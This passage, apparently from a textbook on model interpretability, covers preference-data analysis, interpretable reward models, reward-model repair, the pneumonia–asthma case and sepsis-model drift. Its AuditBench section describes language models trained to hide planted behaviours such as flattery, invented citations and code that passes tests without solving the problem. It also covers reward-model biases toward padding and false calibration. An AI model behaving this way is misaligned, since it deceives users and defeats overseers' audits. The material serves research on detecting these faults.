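The third step relates the surviving features to the annotators' choices, using a logistic regression for each feature:

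Pr(A chosen) = σ( α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ )

Here ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. Including it keeps a feature from seeming to affect which answer is chosen merely because it tends to occur in longer answers. The coefficient βⱼ is hard to interpret directly, so the researchers convert it into a change in win rate, which is how much the feature changes an answer's predicted chance of being chosen when both answers are the same length.

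They applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit comments. To measure how much the features miss, they compared them with a reward model trained on the same choices. On average the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who found nothing objectionable in the list of features for HH-RLHF would still have little assurance about the dataset, because the list leaves out most of what a reward model could learn from those choices.

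Factual accuracy may be some of the missing part. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. Their method would therefore be poor at detecting when annotators had chosen confident falsehoods.

### Votes against refusals

Refusing a request had the largest effect on LMArena, lowering an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. The researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found refusals of toxic requests next to answers that often provided unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer, so their dislike of refusals can't be explained only by models sometimes refusing reasonable requests.

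The researchers then reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of the pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the original reward model did much worse than chance, as expected if it had learned to score unsafe answers higher. Performance on the other parts of the test stayed about the same. The retrained model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the experiment did not measure how a language model trained on its scores would behave.

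This is a real wrong objective that nobody planted. But as with the hospital algorithm, researchers first found the problem by comparing outcomes. Earlier work had shown that training on LMArena votes made language models less safe. The features helped diagnose the problem. They also identified which votes to change, which a benchmark score could not have done.

The votes are accurate if LMArena exists to record what its visitors like, but they are a poor objective for training an assistant that should refuse some of what visitors ask for. The researchers had to decide that these votes should be reversed. When they recalculated LMArena's leaderboard with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on its rating scale.

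Mixing datasets can hide such a decision. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers an answer's win rate by 14 points, roughly the opposite of the pattern on LMArena. Developers often train one model on several datasets, and conflicting patterns like these may partly cancel out or have unintended effects.

### Correlation in the choices

The features predict annotators' choices but may not have caused them, as Movva and colleagues note. For example, answers in the Community Alignment dataset that emphasise environmental sustainability do 34 points worse. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that this was probably because sustainability had nothing to do with what users had asked. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

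The correlation is still useful for finding a wrong objective, because a reward model can learn a pattern whether or not it reflects anyone's reasons. A reward model trained on these choices might give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability, even when the user has asked how to travel with less pollution. The developers could prevent this by adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant.

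The annotators' explanations give the features some support. In 60% of 5,000 cases from Community Alignment, a language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the reason the annotator wrote. For four inactive features picked at random, the figure was 33%, which suggests that the model accepted loose matches or many of the features are rather general.

The first two steps of the method can also show, before anyone votes, what the preference data will be missing. If the two answers in every pair express the same kind of values, whether secular or traditional, a reward model can't learn which kind the annotators prefer, however many votes they cast. The answers in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. They differ more in content in Community Alignment, where one language model wrote four answers to each prompt under instructions to reflect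 diverse values.

Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from their method with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of which response was chosen, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles for LMArena captured the votes for unsafe answers. The comparison is not independent, since the researchers invented one of the methods, and Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF when they put both sets into one regression. They consider the methods complementary because theirs finds specific patterns and Inverse Constitutional AI finds broad principles.

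### Reward models with readable parts

A list of patterns in the choices does not tell developers which of them a particular reward model has learned. One way to find out is to build the reward model from readable parts. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a language model off at its middle layer and attach a sparse autoencoder there. The score is then a weighted sum:

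r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Each zᵢ is the strength of one feature in the model's internal state at the end of the answer, and wᵢ is that feature's learned weight. GPT-4o labels each feature from texts in which it is active. One feature responds to calculations and programming and has a small positive weight. Another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

A developer could look through the weights for a feature that should not raise a score. As with the lender's formula, changing one weight alters the score by a predictable amount and does not affect the scores of answers without that feature. But the sum is laborious to read. The version built on an eight-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which 192 contribute to any one score. The features are also computed by the first half of a language model, which nobody can read directly, so someone who knows every weight still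 cannot predict how rewriting a sentence would change the features and therefore the score. The features' names are post-hoc explanations too, and a wrong name would make a harmful weight seem harmless.

### A two-way test for explanations of reward models

Most reward models don't have such a readable layer. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model, the explainer, to account for an existing reward model's scores. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions of behaviours that might explain the difference in scores.

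To check a description, another language model edits both answers. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A description passes only if adding the behaviour raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the second's.

For example, one prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed behaviour was to answer directly before giving any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. In the stronger answer, moving the statement from the beginning to the end lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both scores changed in the expected direction, so the description passed.

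He and colleagues use the test for training as well as evaluation. They first teach the explainer to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o, then have it produce several candidates for each pair of answers, test them all, and train it to favour descriptions like those that pass. In the best setting, 48.4% of the explainer's descriptions passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's own descriptions of the same reward model and 21.1% of those from an older method with a fixed list of attributes. On two other reward models, the best explainers had pass rates of 41% and 45%.

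If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of descriptions would pass. The pass rate for irrelevant edits is probably higher, because a language model may accidentally improve a poor answer or damage a good one when rewriting it.

The test is also lenient because it counts any movement in the right direction, however small. In one published example, the behaviour was inviting the user to say what type of wave they meant. Deleting the invitation from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.31, from 4.63 to 4.31. The edit to the weaker answer raised its score by much more, but it also replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and removing that question may explain part of the improvement.

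A failed test is also ambiguous, because the description may be wrong, the edit may have been clumsy, or the behaviour may matter only in combination with something else, such as a list that helps when the answer has several steps. But a reader can't tell whether an untested description would pass. Since fewer than half do, it is sensible to treat each one as a hypothesis and run the edits before acting on it.

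In another of the paper's measurements, the researchers gave a language model each description and asked which of the two answers fitted it better. For the explainer with the 48.4% pass rate, the model picked the higher-scoring answer 91.6% of the time. So most of the descriptions were plausible, since they correctly identified something the higher-scoring answer had more of, but fewer than half passed the test of faithfulness, in which the researchers changed that feature. Two answers usually differ in many ways at once, so a description can easily mislead a reader by correctly naming a difference that has little to do with the score.

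### Repairing a reward model

To find biases, the researchers took 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a description only if it passed the two-way test and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. From these they identified six suspicious behaviours, including padding, polished language, assertive wording, repeating the user's details back to them, and adding precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence", that make an answer look well calibrated.

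Requiring that the reward model disagree with human choices gives the search an outside standard, but the search can then miss wrong objectives that those choices reflect. For example, a reward model that had accurately learned LMArena voters' dislike of refusals would agree with those voters, so this filter would discard the evidence.

To repair the reward model, the researchers had GPT-4o add one suspicious behaviour at a time to answers that people had rejected, then trained the model to keep scoring the chosen answer higher. Half of the training pairs contained these altered answers and half were ordinary. They trained a control model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two tests for superficial biases and on JudgeBench, a test of general judgement.

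| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | Original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork | Original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
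| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Targeted training gave the best results on both bias tests for all three models. But training on ordinary pairs alone produced at least 60% of the improvement on RewardHackBench, so the explanations account for at most 40% of it. The explanations made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models. Skywork started higher and barely changed with either kind of training.

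### Auditing the trained language model

Repairing the data and the reward model does not guarantee that the language model has learned the intended rule. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compare tools for examining the language model itself. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations, agreeing with users who are wrong, and writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem.

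The auditor in these experiments is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is examining, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. It ends each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any guess is right. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools use an auxiliary language model to write many varied prompts, run the examined model on them, and return the results. The most successful tool has the examined model continue raw text instead of replying in a conversation, and it raised success to 58.0%. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the auditor had to write the prompts for the same techniques itself, it did no better than with plain chat. The improvement came from more varied prompts and did not require access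 to the model's internals.

Tools that read or alter the model's internal state did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, made almost no difference on another, and lowered success by three to four points on the hardest models. One tool, which pushes the internal state in a direction associated with honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Models altered in this way often reported faults they did not have, so the auditor wasted effort on false leads.

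Individual cases are more encouraging. One model had a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific legislation. The auditor found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments. The auditor used those features to decide what to ask about. But two of the tools that only prompt the model found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

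For the model that wrote code to pass particular tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor nevertheless kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to work out what the model was doing. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool provides relevant evidence but the auditor doesn't turn it into the right hypothesis. A more capable auditor might do so, so the results only show how well the tools work when one fairly small model uses them.

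### Planted behaviours and accidental ones

It is unclear how far these results apply to objectives that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find because they come from short, narrow extra training. Earlier research suggests that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal state. An objective that a model picks up gradually, from millions of scores, could be spread more widely.

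The auditor also had the advantage of knowing there was a behaviour to find. It could make ten guesses without penalty for the nine wrong ones. A developer who examines a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden objective, and every false alarm takes time to investigate.

In another respect, the planted behaviours may be harder to find than accidental ones, because the models do not disclose them. A model that has accidentally learned to pad its answers will do so for anyone who asks it a question, and flattery was easy to find through ordinary chat for the same reason. With habits like these, the more likely difficulty is that people see them without asking where they came from.

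The ranking of the tools may not carry over either. The raw-text tool did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, succeeding more than 80% of the time. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, its advantage was modest and largely disappeared in the most difficult cases. This makes sense, because a model that has read descriptions of its own behaviour can reproduce them when it continues a text. No such documents exist for an objective that emerged from a reward model, so the model may have no description for the tool to bring out.

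The preference for unsafe answers in LMArena votes could provide a better test, because it arose by accident and researchers know where it came from. They could train one language model on the original votes and another on the corrected ones, then give both to auditors who have not seen either set of votes. The auditors would have to identify which model, if any, had learned something its developers did not want, and wrongly flagging a model would count against them.

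## The model may lack a feature it needs

Even with the right objective, a model can mislead its users if its data leave out a cause of the outcome. As Weld and Bansal point out, training attributes the missing cause's effect to a correlated feature in the model. That feature's weight then summarizes the data accurately but is a poor guide to the feature's own effect on the outcome.

This fault is easy to confuse with a shortcut. Developers can delete a shortcut such as "Posting" and lose nothing of value, but asthma really does affect how dangerous pneumonia is. A model that gets this effect wrong because it has no record of treatment needs that data, and deleting asthma would remove useful information without adding the missing record.

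### How a missing cause changes a weight

Suppose the outcome y depends on a recorded feature x and an unrecorded one z:

y = α + βx + γz + e

Here e is unrelated noise. The straight line that best predicts z from x is

z = δ₀ + δx + u

where u is the part of z that is uncorrelated with x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (α + γδ₀) + (β + γδ)x + (γu + e)

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with x. With enough data, a linear model that has only x will therefore give it a weight of β + γδ instead of β. Statisticians call the extra γδ omitted-variable bias. It is zero if z has no effect on the outcome (γ = 0) or is uncorrelated with x (δ = 0). If z affects the outcome but is uncorrelated with x, the model predicts less precisely but its weight on x is right, so no one can tell from the weight that z is missing. With several recorded features, δ measures the link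 between x and z among people who are alike in all the other recorded features.

For an illustration, let the true risk of dying from pneumonia be

risk = 0.15 + 0.05 × asthma − 0.12 × intensive care

where each feature is 1 or 0. Suppose 90% of asthma patients and 10% of other patients get intensive care, so δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In a model without the care feature, asthma appears to change the risk by 0.05 − 0.12 × 0.8 = −0.046. The model gives patients without asthma a score of 0.15 − 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.138, and patients with asthma a score of 0.138 − 0.046 = 0.092.

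Both scores match the death rates in the data. Of every 1,000 asthma patients, 900 get intensive care and 72 of them die. Of the other 100, 20 die, for a total of 92 deaths. The scores become a problem when a hospital uses them to decide whom to send home. With a cutoff of 0.10, it would send home the asthma patients, whose risk without intensive care is 0.20, and admit everyone else, whose risk without intensive care is 0.15.

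### The pneumonia study

The illustration is based on a 1990s project. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. They wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. Their data covered 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 features, including asthma, from more than 250. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

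The methods included a neural network with about 600 weights, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. A typical rule predicted death if systolic blood pressure was below 60. The researchers compared death rates among the patients each model expected to survive. For any given number of such patients, the rates were within one percentage point of each other.

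*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner found a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary on the website of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals probably admitted most of these patients immediately. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner (Caruana, 2017). These patients would then have survived more often because doctors treated them earlier and more aggressively.

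The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected this, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change its weight for asthma by hand.

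Choosing logistic regression over the neural network reduced accuracy only slightly on these data. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. On another pneumonia dataset the gap was much larger, with an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression.

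Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 single-feature terms and ten pairwise terms on the same patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

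Neither the 1997 paper nor an earlier one about the rule learner reports the asthma rule, so the account of its discovery depends on Caruana's recollection. The 2015 model independently confirms that the pattern is in the data. The explanation for the pattern is less certain, because the 46 features describe patients around the time of admission, not the care they received. Caruana and colleagues therefore could not use them to compare treated and untreated asthma patients.

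Another possible explanation is that doctors admitted asthma patients as a precaution even when their pneumonia was mild. Since the data cover only people in hospital, the asthma patients would then have been less ill than the others from the start. If so, the model would need a better measure of severity, or data on the patients whom doctors sent home, and adding a record of intensive care would not fix it.

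### What the hospital data could not test

Cooper and colleagues knew that their data had this weakness. They state that their project relied on the assumption that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. Asthma patients are a likely counterexample.

The test patients had all been in hospital too, so a good test result did not support the assumption. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) points out that any model trained on these data really predicts death among inpatients. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die. One set of rules met this standard. It labelled 1,521 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. But all 1,521 were treated in hospital, so the figure cannot show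 how many would have died at home.

A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would answer the question, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical because some severely ill patients would go without hospital care. They planned instead to use records of patients whom doctors had chosen to treat at home.

Whether a feature is missing also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model good for health insurers, although it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under usual care, which for asthma patients may well include intensive care, whereas a doctor needs to know the risk without intensive care.

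### Two repairs

Weld and Bansal describe two ways to repair the model. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, or the developers can add a feature related to care and retrain the model. The table shows both repairs applied to the illustration, with intensive care itself as the added feature.

| Patient | True risk | Original model | Asthma term set to zero | Care feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
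| Asthma, no intensive care | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.138 | 0.20 |
| Asthma, intensive care | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.138 | 0.08 |
| No asthma, no intensive care | 0.15 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.15 |
| No asthma, intensive care | 0.03 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.03 |

Setting the asthma term to zero improves the score for the untreated asthma patient, but the score is still much too low. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, made this edit to a model of the same pneumonia data after discussing it with a physician. They call it conservative because asthma patients may be at higher risk than others. An expert could give asthma a positive weight instead, but would have to get its size from another source.

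The edit also makes the model look worse on hospital data. It now predicts that 13.8% of asthma patients will die, when only 9.2% do. A developer who accepted only edits that improved the test score would reject this one.

Deleting the asthma feature and retraining differs from setting its term to zero because, as Caruana and colleagues warn, retraining without a feature changes the curves of features correlated with it. The terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease could then take on part of the effect of asthma patients' treatment, where it would be harder to recognise.

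Adding the care feature gives the right answer in the illustration only if the doctor runs the model with intensive care set to 0, because the patient has not yet received any care when the doctor must decide. The result is the patient's risk without intensive care. The data must also include some asthma patients who did not get intensive care. If all asthma patients got it and nobody else did, the two features would be identical, and the model could learn only their combined effect, 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07.

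A substitute for the care feature may not be enough. Weld and Bansal suggest recording whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist. Suppose that among patients with the same record of specialist visits, those with asthma were still 50 percentage points more likely to get intensive care. The asthma term would then be 0.05 − 0.12 × 0.5 = −0.01, which still has the wrong sign. Doctors also tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care, so even with a perfect record of who received it, the model may learn that it is dangerous if the other features measure severity badly.

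### Distortions that look reasonable

Intelligibility helps with a missing feature if its absence distorts a term that people can read and an expert recognises that the term is wrong. Asthma was an unusually easy case, because doctors already knew it was dangerous and the distortion was large enough to reverse the sign of asthma's term.

If instead only 40% of asthma patients in the illustration got intensive care, compared with 10% of the others, asthma would appear to raise the risk by 0.05 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.014. A doctor who expects asthma to raise the risk would find this reasonable. Yet an untreated asthma patient would get a score of 0.152 when the true risk is 0.20. Asthma appears to lower the risk only if the difference in care exceeds 0.05 / 0.12, or about 42 percentage points. With a smaller difference, the model can still considerably underestimate the danger to untreated asthma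 patients without surprising anyone.

The real model has a term that may be reasonable in this way. It lowers the predicted risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors don't usually order the test for people who appear healthy. If so, the missing feature is the doctor's impression of the patient, and the absence of a test result stands in for it. Few experts would object to the lower risk, but a very ill patient whose doctor forgot to order the test would get the same reduction.

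Experts may also disagree about what an odd curve means. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk falls after the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues think this is probably an accident of having so few patients that old. Weld and Bansal suggest that doctors may treat people more aggressively once they reach 100, in which case care is again the missing feature. The curve fits both explanations, so choosing between them would require more data.

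### Equally accurate models with different curves

Correlated features can also make a model's coefficients misleading, even when no cause is missing. Suppose two features always have the same value and the outcome rises by 4 whenever both rise by 1. The models 4x₁, 2x₁ + 2x₂ and 10x₁ − 6x₂ then make identical predictions, but in the last one x₂ seems to lower the outcome. Real features are rarely identical, but when they are strongly correlated, models with very different coefficients can make almost the same predictions, and training may produce any of them.

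In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found such disagreements between additive models of reoffending by 6,172 defendants in Florida. Three models, each trained by a different method, had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. Two of them showed an effect of race and the third showed none. Of those two, one showed risk rising steeply with length of stay and the other showed no effect of it.

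The model with no race effect used a method that, at each step, adjusts whichever feature reduces the error most. This method can assign the effect of race to stronger features correlated with it. A version that adjusted each feature in turn was about as accurate and showed a much larger race effect. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend the second version for finding bias, although they acknowledge there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes.

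The modeling method can also determine whether the effect of a missing treatment feature is visible. In intensive-care data, models built from decision trees showed dips in predicted risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Two other methods produced curves that were too smooth or flat to show them. But the dips are not conclusive evidence of treatment. When the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225.

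Accuracy was a poor guide to which curves to believe. On the pneumonia data, models built from smooth curves called splines had an AUC of 0.852, and the best methods had 0.853. Chang and colleagues then replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from known curves and measured how well each method recovered those curves. They scored each method from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) on five sets of known curves and kept its lowest score. That score was 3.6 for splines and 64.4 for another method with an AUC of 0.853.

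Instead of comparing a few models, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the set of all additive models that are nearly as good as the best one. Let ω be a model's list of weights, ω* the best list, L the training loss, and θ the largest loss that still counts as good. For a fixed division of the features into ranges, the good models are roughly those for which

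½(ω − ω*)ᵀH(ω − ω*) ≤ θ − L(ω*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best ones. If two features are strongly correlated, raising one weight while lowering the other hardly changes the loss, so the set of good models extends far in that direction. Zhong and colleagues use this set to find each feature's smallest and largest importance among the good models. If the range is wide, an expert has reason not to rely on a single curve.

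A narrow range doesn't show that the model has every feature it needs. In the illustration, any accurate model without the care feature will give asthma a weight near −0.046, because that is the pattern in the data. The importance measure also ignores the sign of each effect, so a feature that wrongly lowers the predicted risk can have the same importance as one that correctly raises it.

### Reading the whole model before use

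A missing feature calls for a global explanation, because the fault is in what the model has learned about a whole group of patients. A local explanation can easily hide it. For a separate model of hospital readmissions, Caruana and colleagues explain each prediction by showing the six terms that most raise the patient's risk. If the pneumonia model's terms were ranked the same way, the asthma term would be near the bottom of the full list, because it lowers the predicted risk.

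The explanation also has to use features its reader understands. A doctor can question the claim that asthma protects people, but not an unnamed number inside a neural network. The reader should know how hospitals treat patients as well as how the disease works, since the doctors needed both to explain the asthma rule. The reader should also read the model before anyone uses it, because otherwise the first evidence of a mistake could be the deaths of patients it wrongly labelled low-risk.

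That is practical for the 56 terms of the pneumonia model. The readmission model has more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot examine so many carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, measured for example by how much accuracy falls without each term, or by the largest change each can make to any one patient's risk. It is safer to use both measures, because a term that affects only a small group of patients may rank low on accuracy even if it is dangerous for them.

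## The data may change after training

Distributional drift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Because of drift, a model can be accurate when a hospital installs it and unreliable three years later, even if nobody has changed its weights. An expert who inspects the whole model before deployment can judge only what it learned from the old data.

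### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts. The probability of seeing a particular x together with a particular y factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In input drift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients. The risk at any given age stays the same, but more patients are now of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. The drop in the pneumonia model's predicted risk after age 100, which may be an accident of sparse data, would do more harm in a hospital with many centenarians.

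In outcome drift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a disease may become rarer while the people who have it show the same signs. Suppose an alert goes off for 60% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. If 70 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the alert goes off for 42 of them and for 93 others, so 31% of alerts are correct. If only 20 in 1,000 have it, the alert goes off for 12 of them and 98 others, so 11% of alerts are correct.

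In concept drift, the relation P(y | x) itself changes. If a new drug saves many pneumonia patients, the model should predict a lower risk for the same age and blood pressure. Concept drift overlaps with outcome drift, because the share of correct alerts, which fell in the last example, is also a value of P(y | x). But an engineer who knows how common the disease has become can correct for outcome drift by multiplying the odds in every prediction by the same factor, while no such correction exists for concept drift in general.

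Using a system can also cause drift. Once senders avoid the words the spam filter blocks, the absence of those words no longer suggests that a message is legitimate. In hospitals, people who respond to a model can change the records later used to test it. Under a common definition of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, a patient counts as possibly infected only if doctors have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to meet the definition, and the alert is more likely to look correct.

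### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that warns doctors about patients who may develop sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed it using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

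In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores that Epic's sepsis model gave for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only about one in eight of whom had sepsis. The model did identify 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the cases in which an alert could have helped most.

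The Michigan result was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model and reports an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

The Michigan study can't establish that this was drift over time, because it did not follow one hospital over several years. Its patients came from a different place as well as a later year. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic used billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may therefore come from this difference in definitions.

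*Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) describes a sepsis model whose performance changed when COVID-19 arrived. At least one large academic hospital had to switch the model off, and alerts per patient rose substantially in a sample of 24 hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a weighted sum, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version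 as of August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The score at which the new version caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. They acknowledge that their sites were already using the new version during the test, so changes in doctors' behaviour may have inflated its accuracy. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which somewhat eases this concern.

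They suggest that the original model may have done badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises in response. This fault was present from the start, and someone might have objected to it if a global explanation had listed antibiotic orders among the main features.

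### One hospital over a decade

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, separated the effect of time from the effect of place by keeping the hospital fixed. They used records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They could not obtain Epic's model, so they built their own from its published list of features, and did the same for a Dascena product that uses only age and six vital signs. For each list of features, they trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads the hourly measurements in order, on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested both on later years. The table gives the AUCs.

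| Features | Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes | Neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's list | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
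| | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

By the last period, the neural network with all of Epic's features was barely better than chance, mainly because the hospital had switched from the ninth edition of the international diagnosis codes to the tenth in October 2015. A model trained on the old codes could not use the new ones. After the switch, the absence of an old diabetes code was no longer evidence that a patient did not have diabetes. Both P(x) and P(y | x) could therefore change for the model even if patients' illnesses did not.

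An ordinary test would have missed this weakness. When Yang and colleagues pooled all the years and split the patients at random, the neural network had an AUC of 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. The codes barely improved accuracy but made the model much more fragile.

The outcome drifted too. The average time at which patients met the definition of sepsis rose from 9 to 12 hours after admission, and doctors took fewer laboratory samples in the first ten hours. Since the definition depends on when doctors take samples, some of this delay probably reflects a change in testing habits rather than in the disease. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's recent acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its mix of patients and, with it, testing habits.

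These results show that a decision made in a hospital's records department can make a model less accurate, though regular retraining could prevent much of the decline. The results do not come from tests of Epic's or Dascena's products.

### Monitoring a model's explanations

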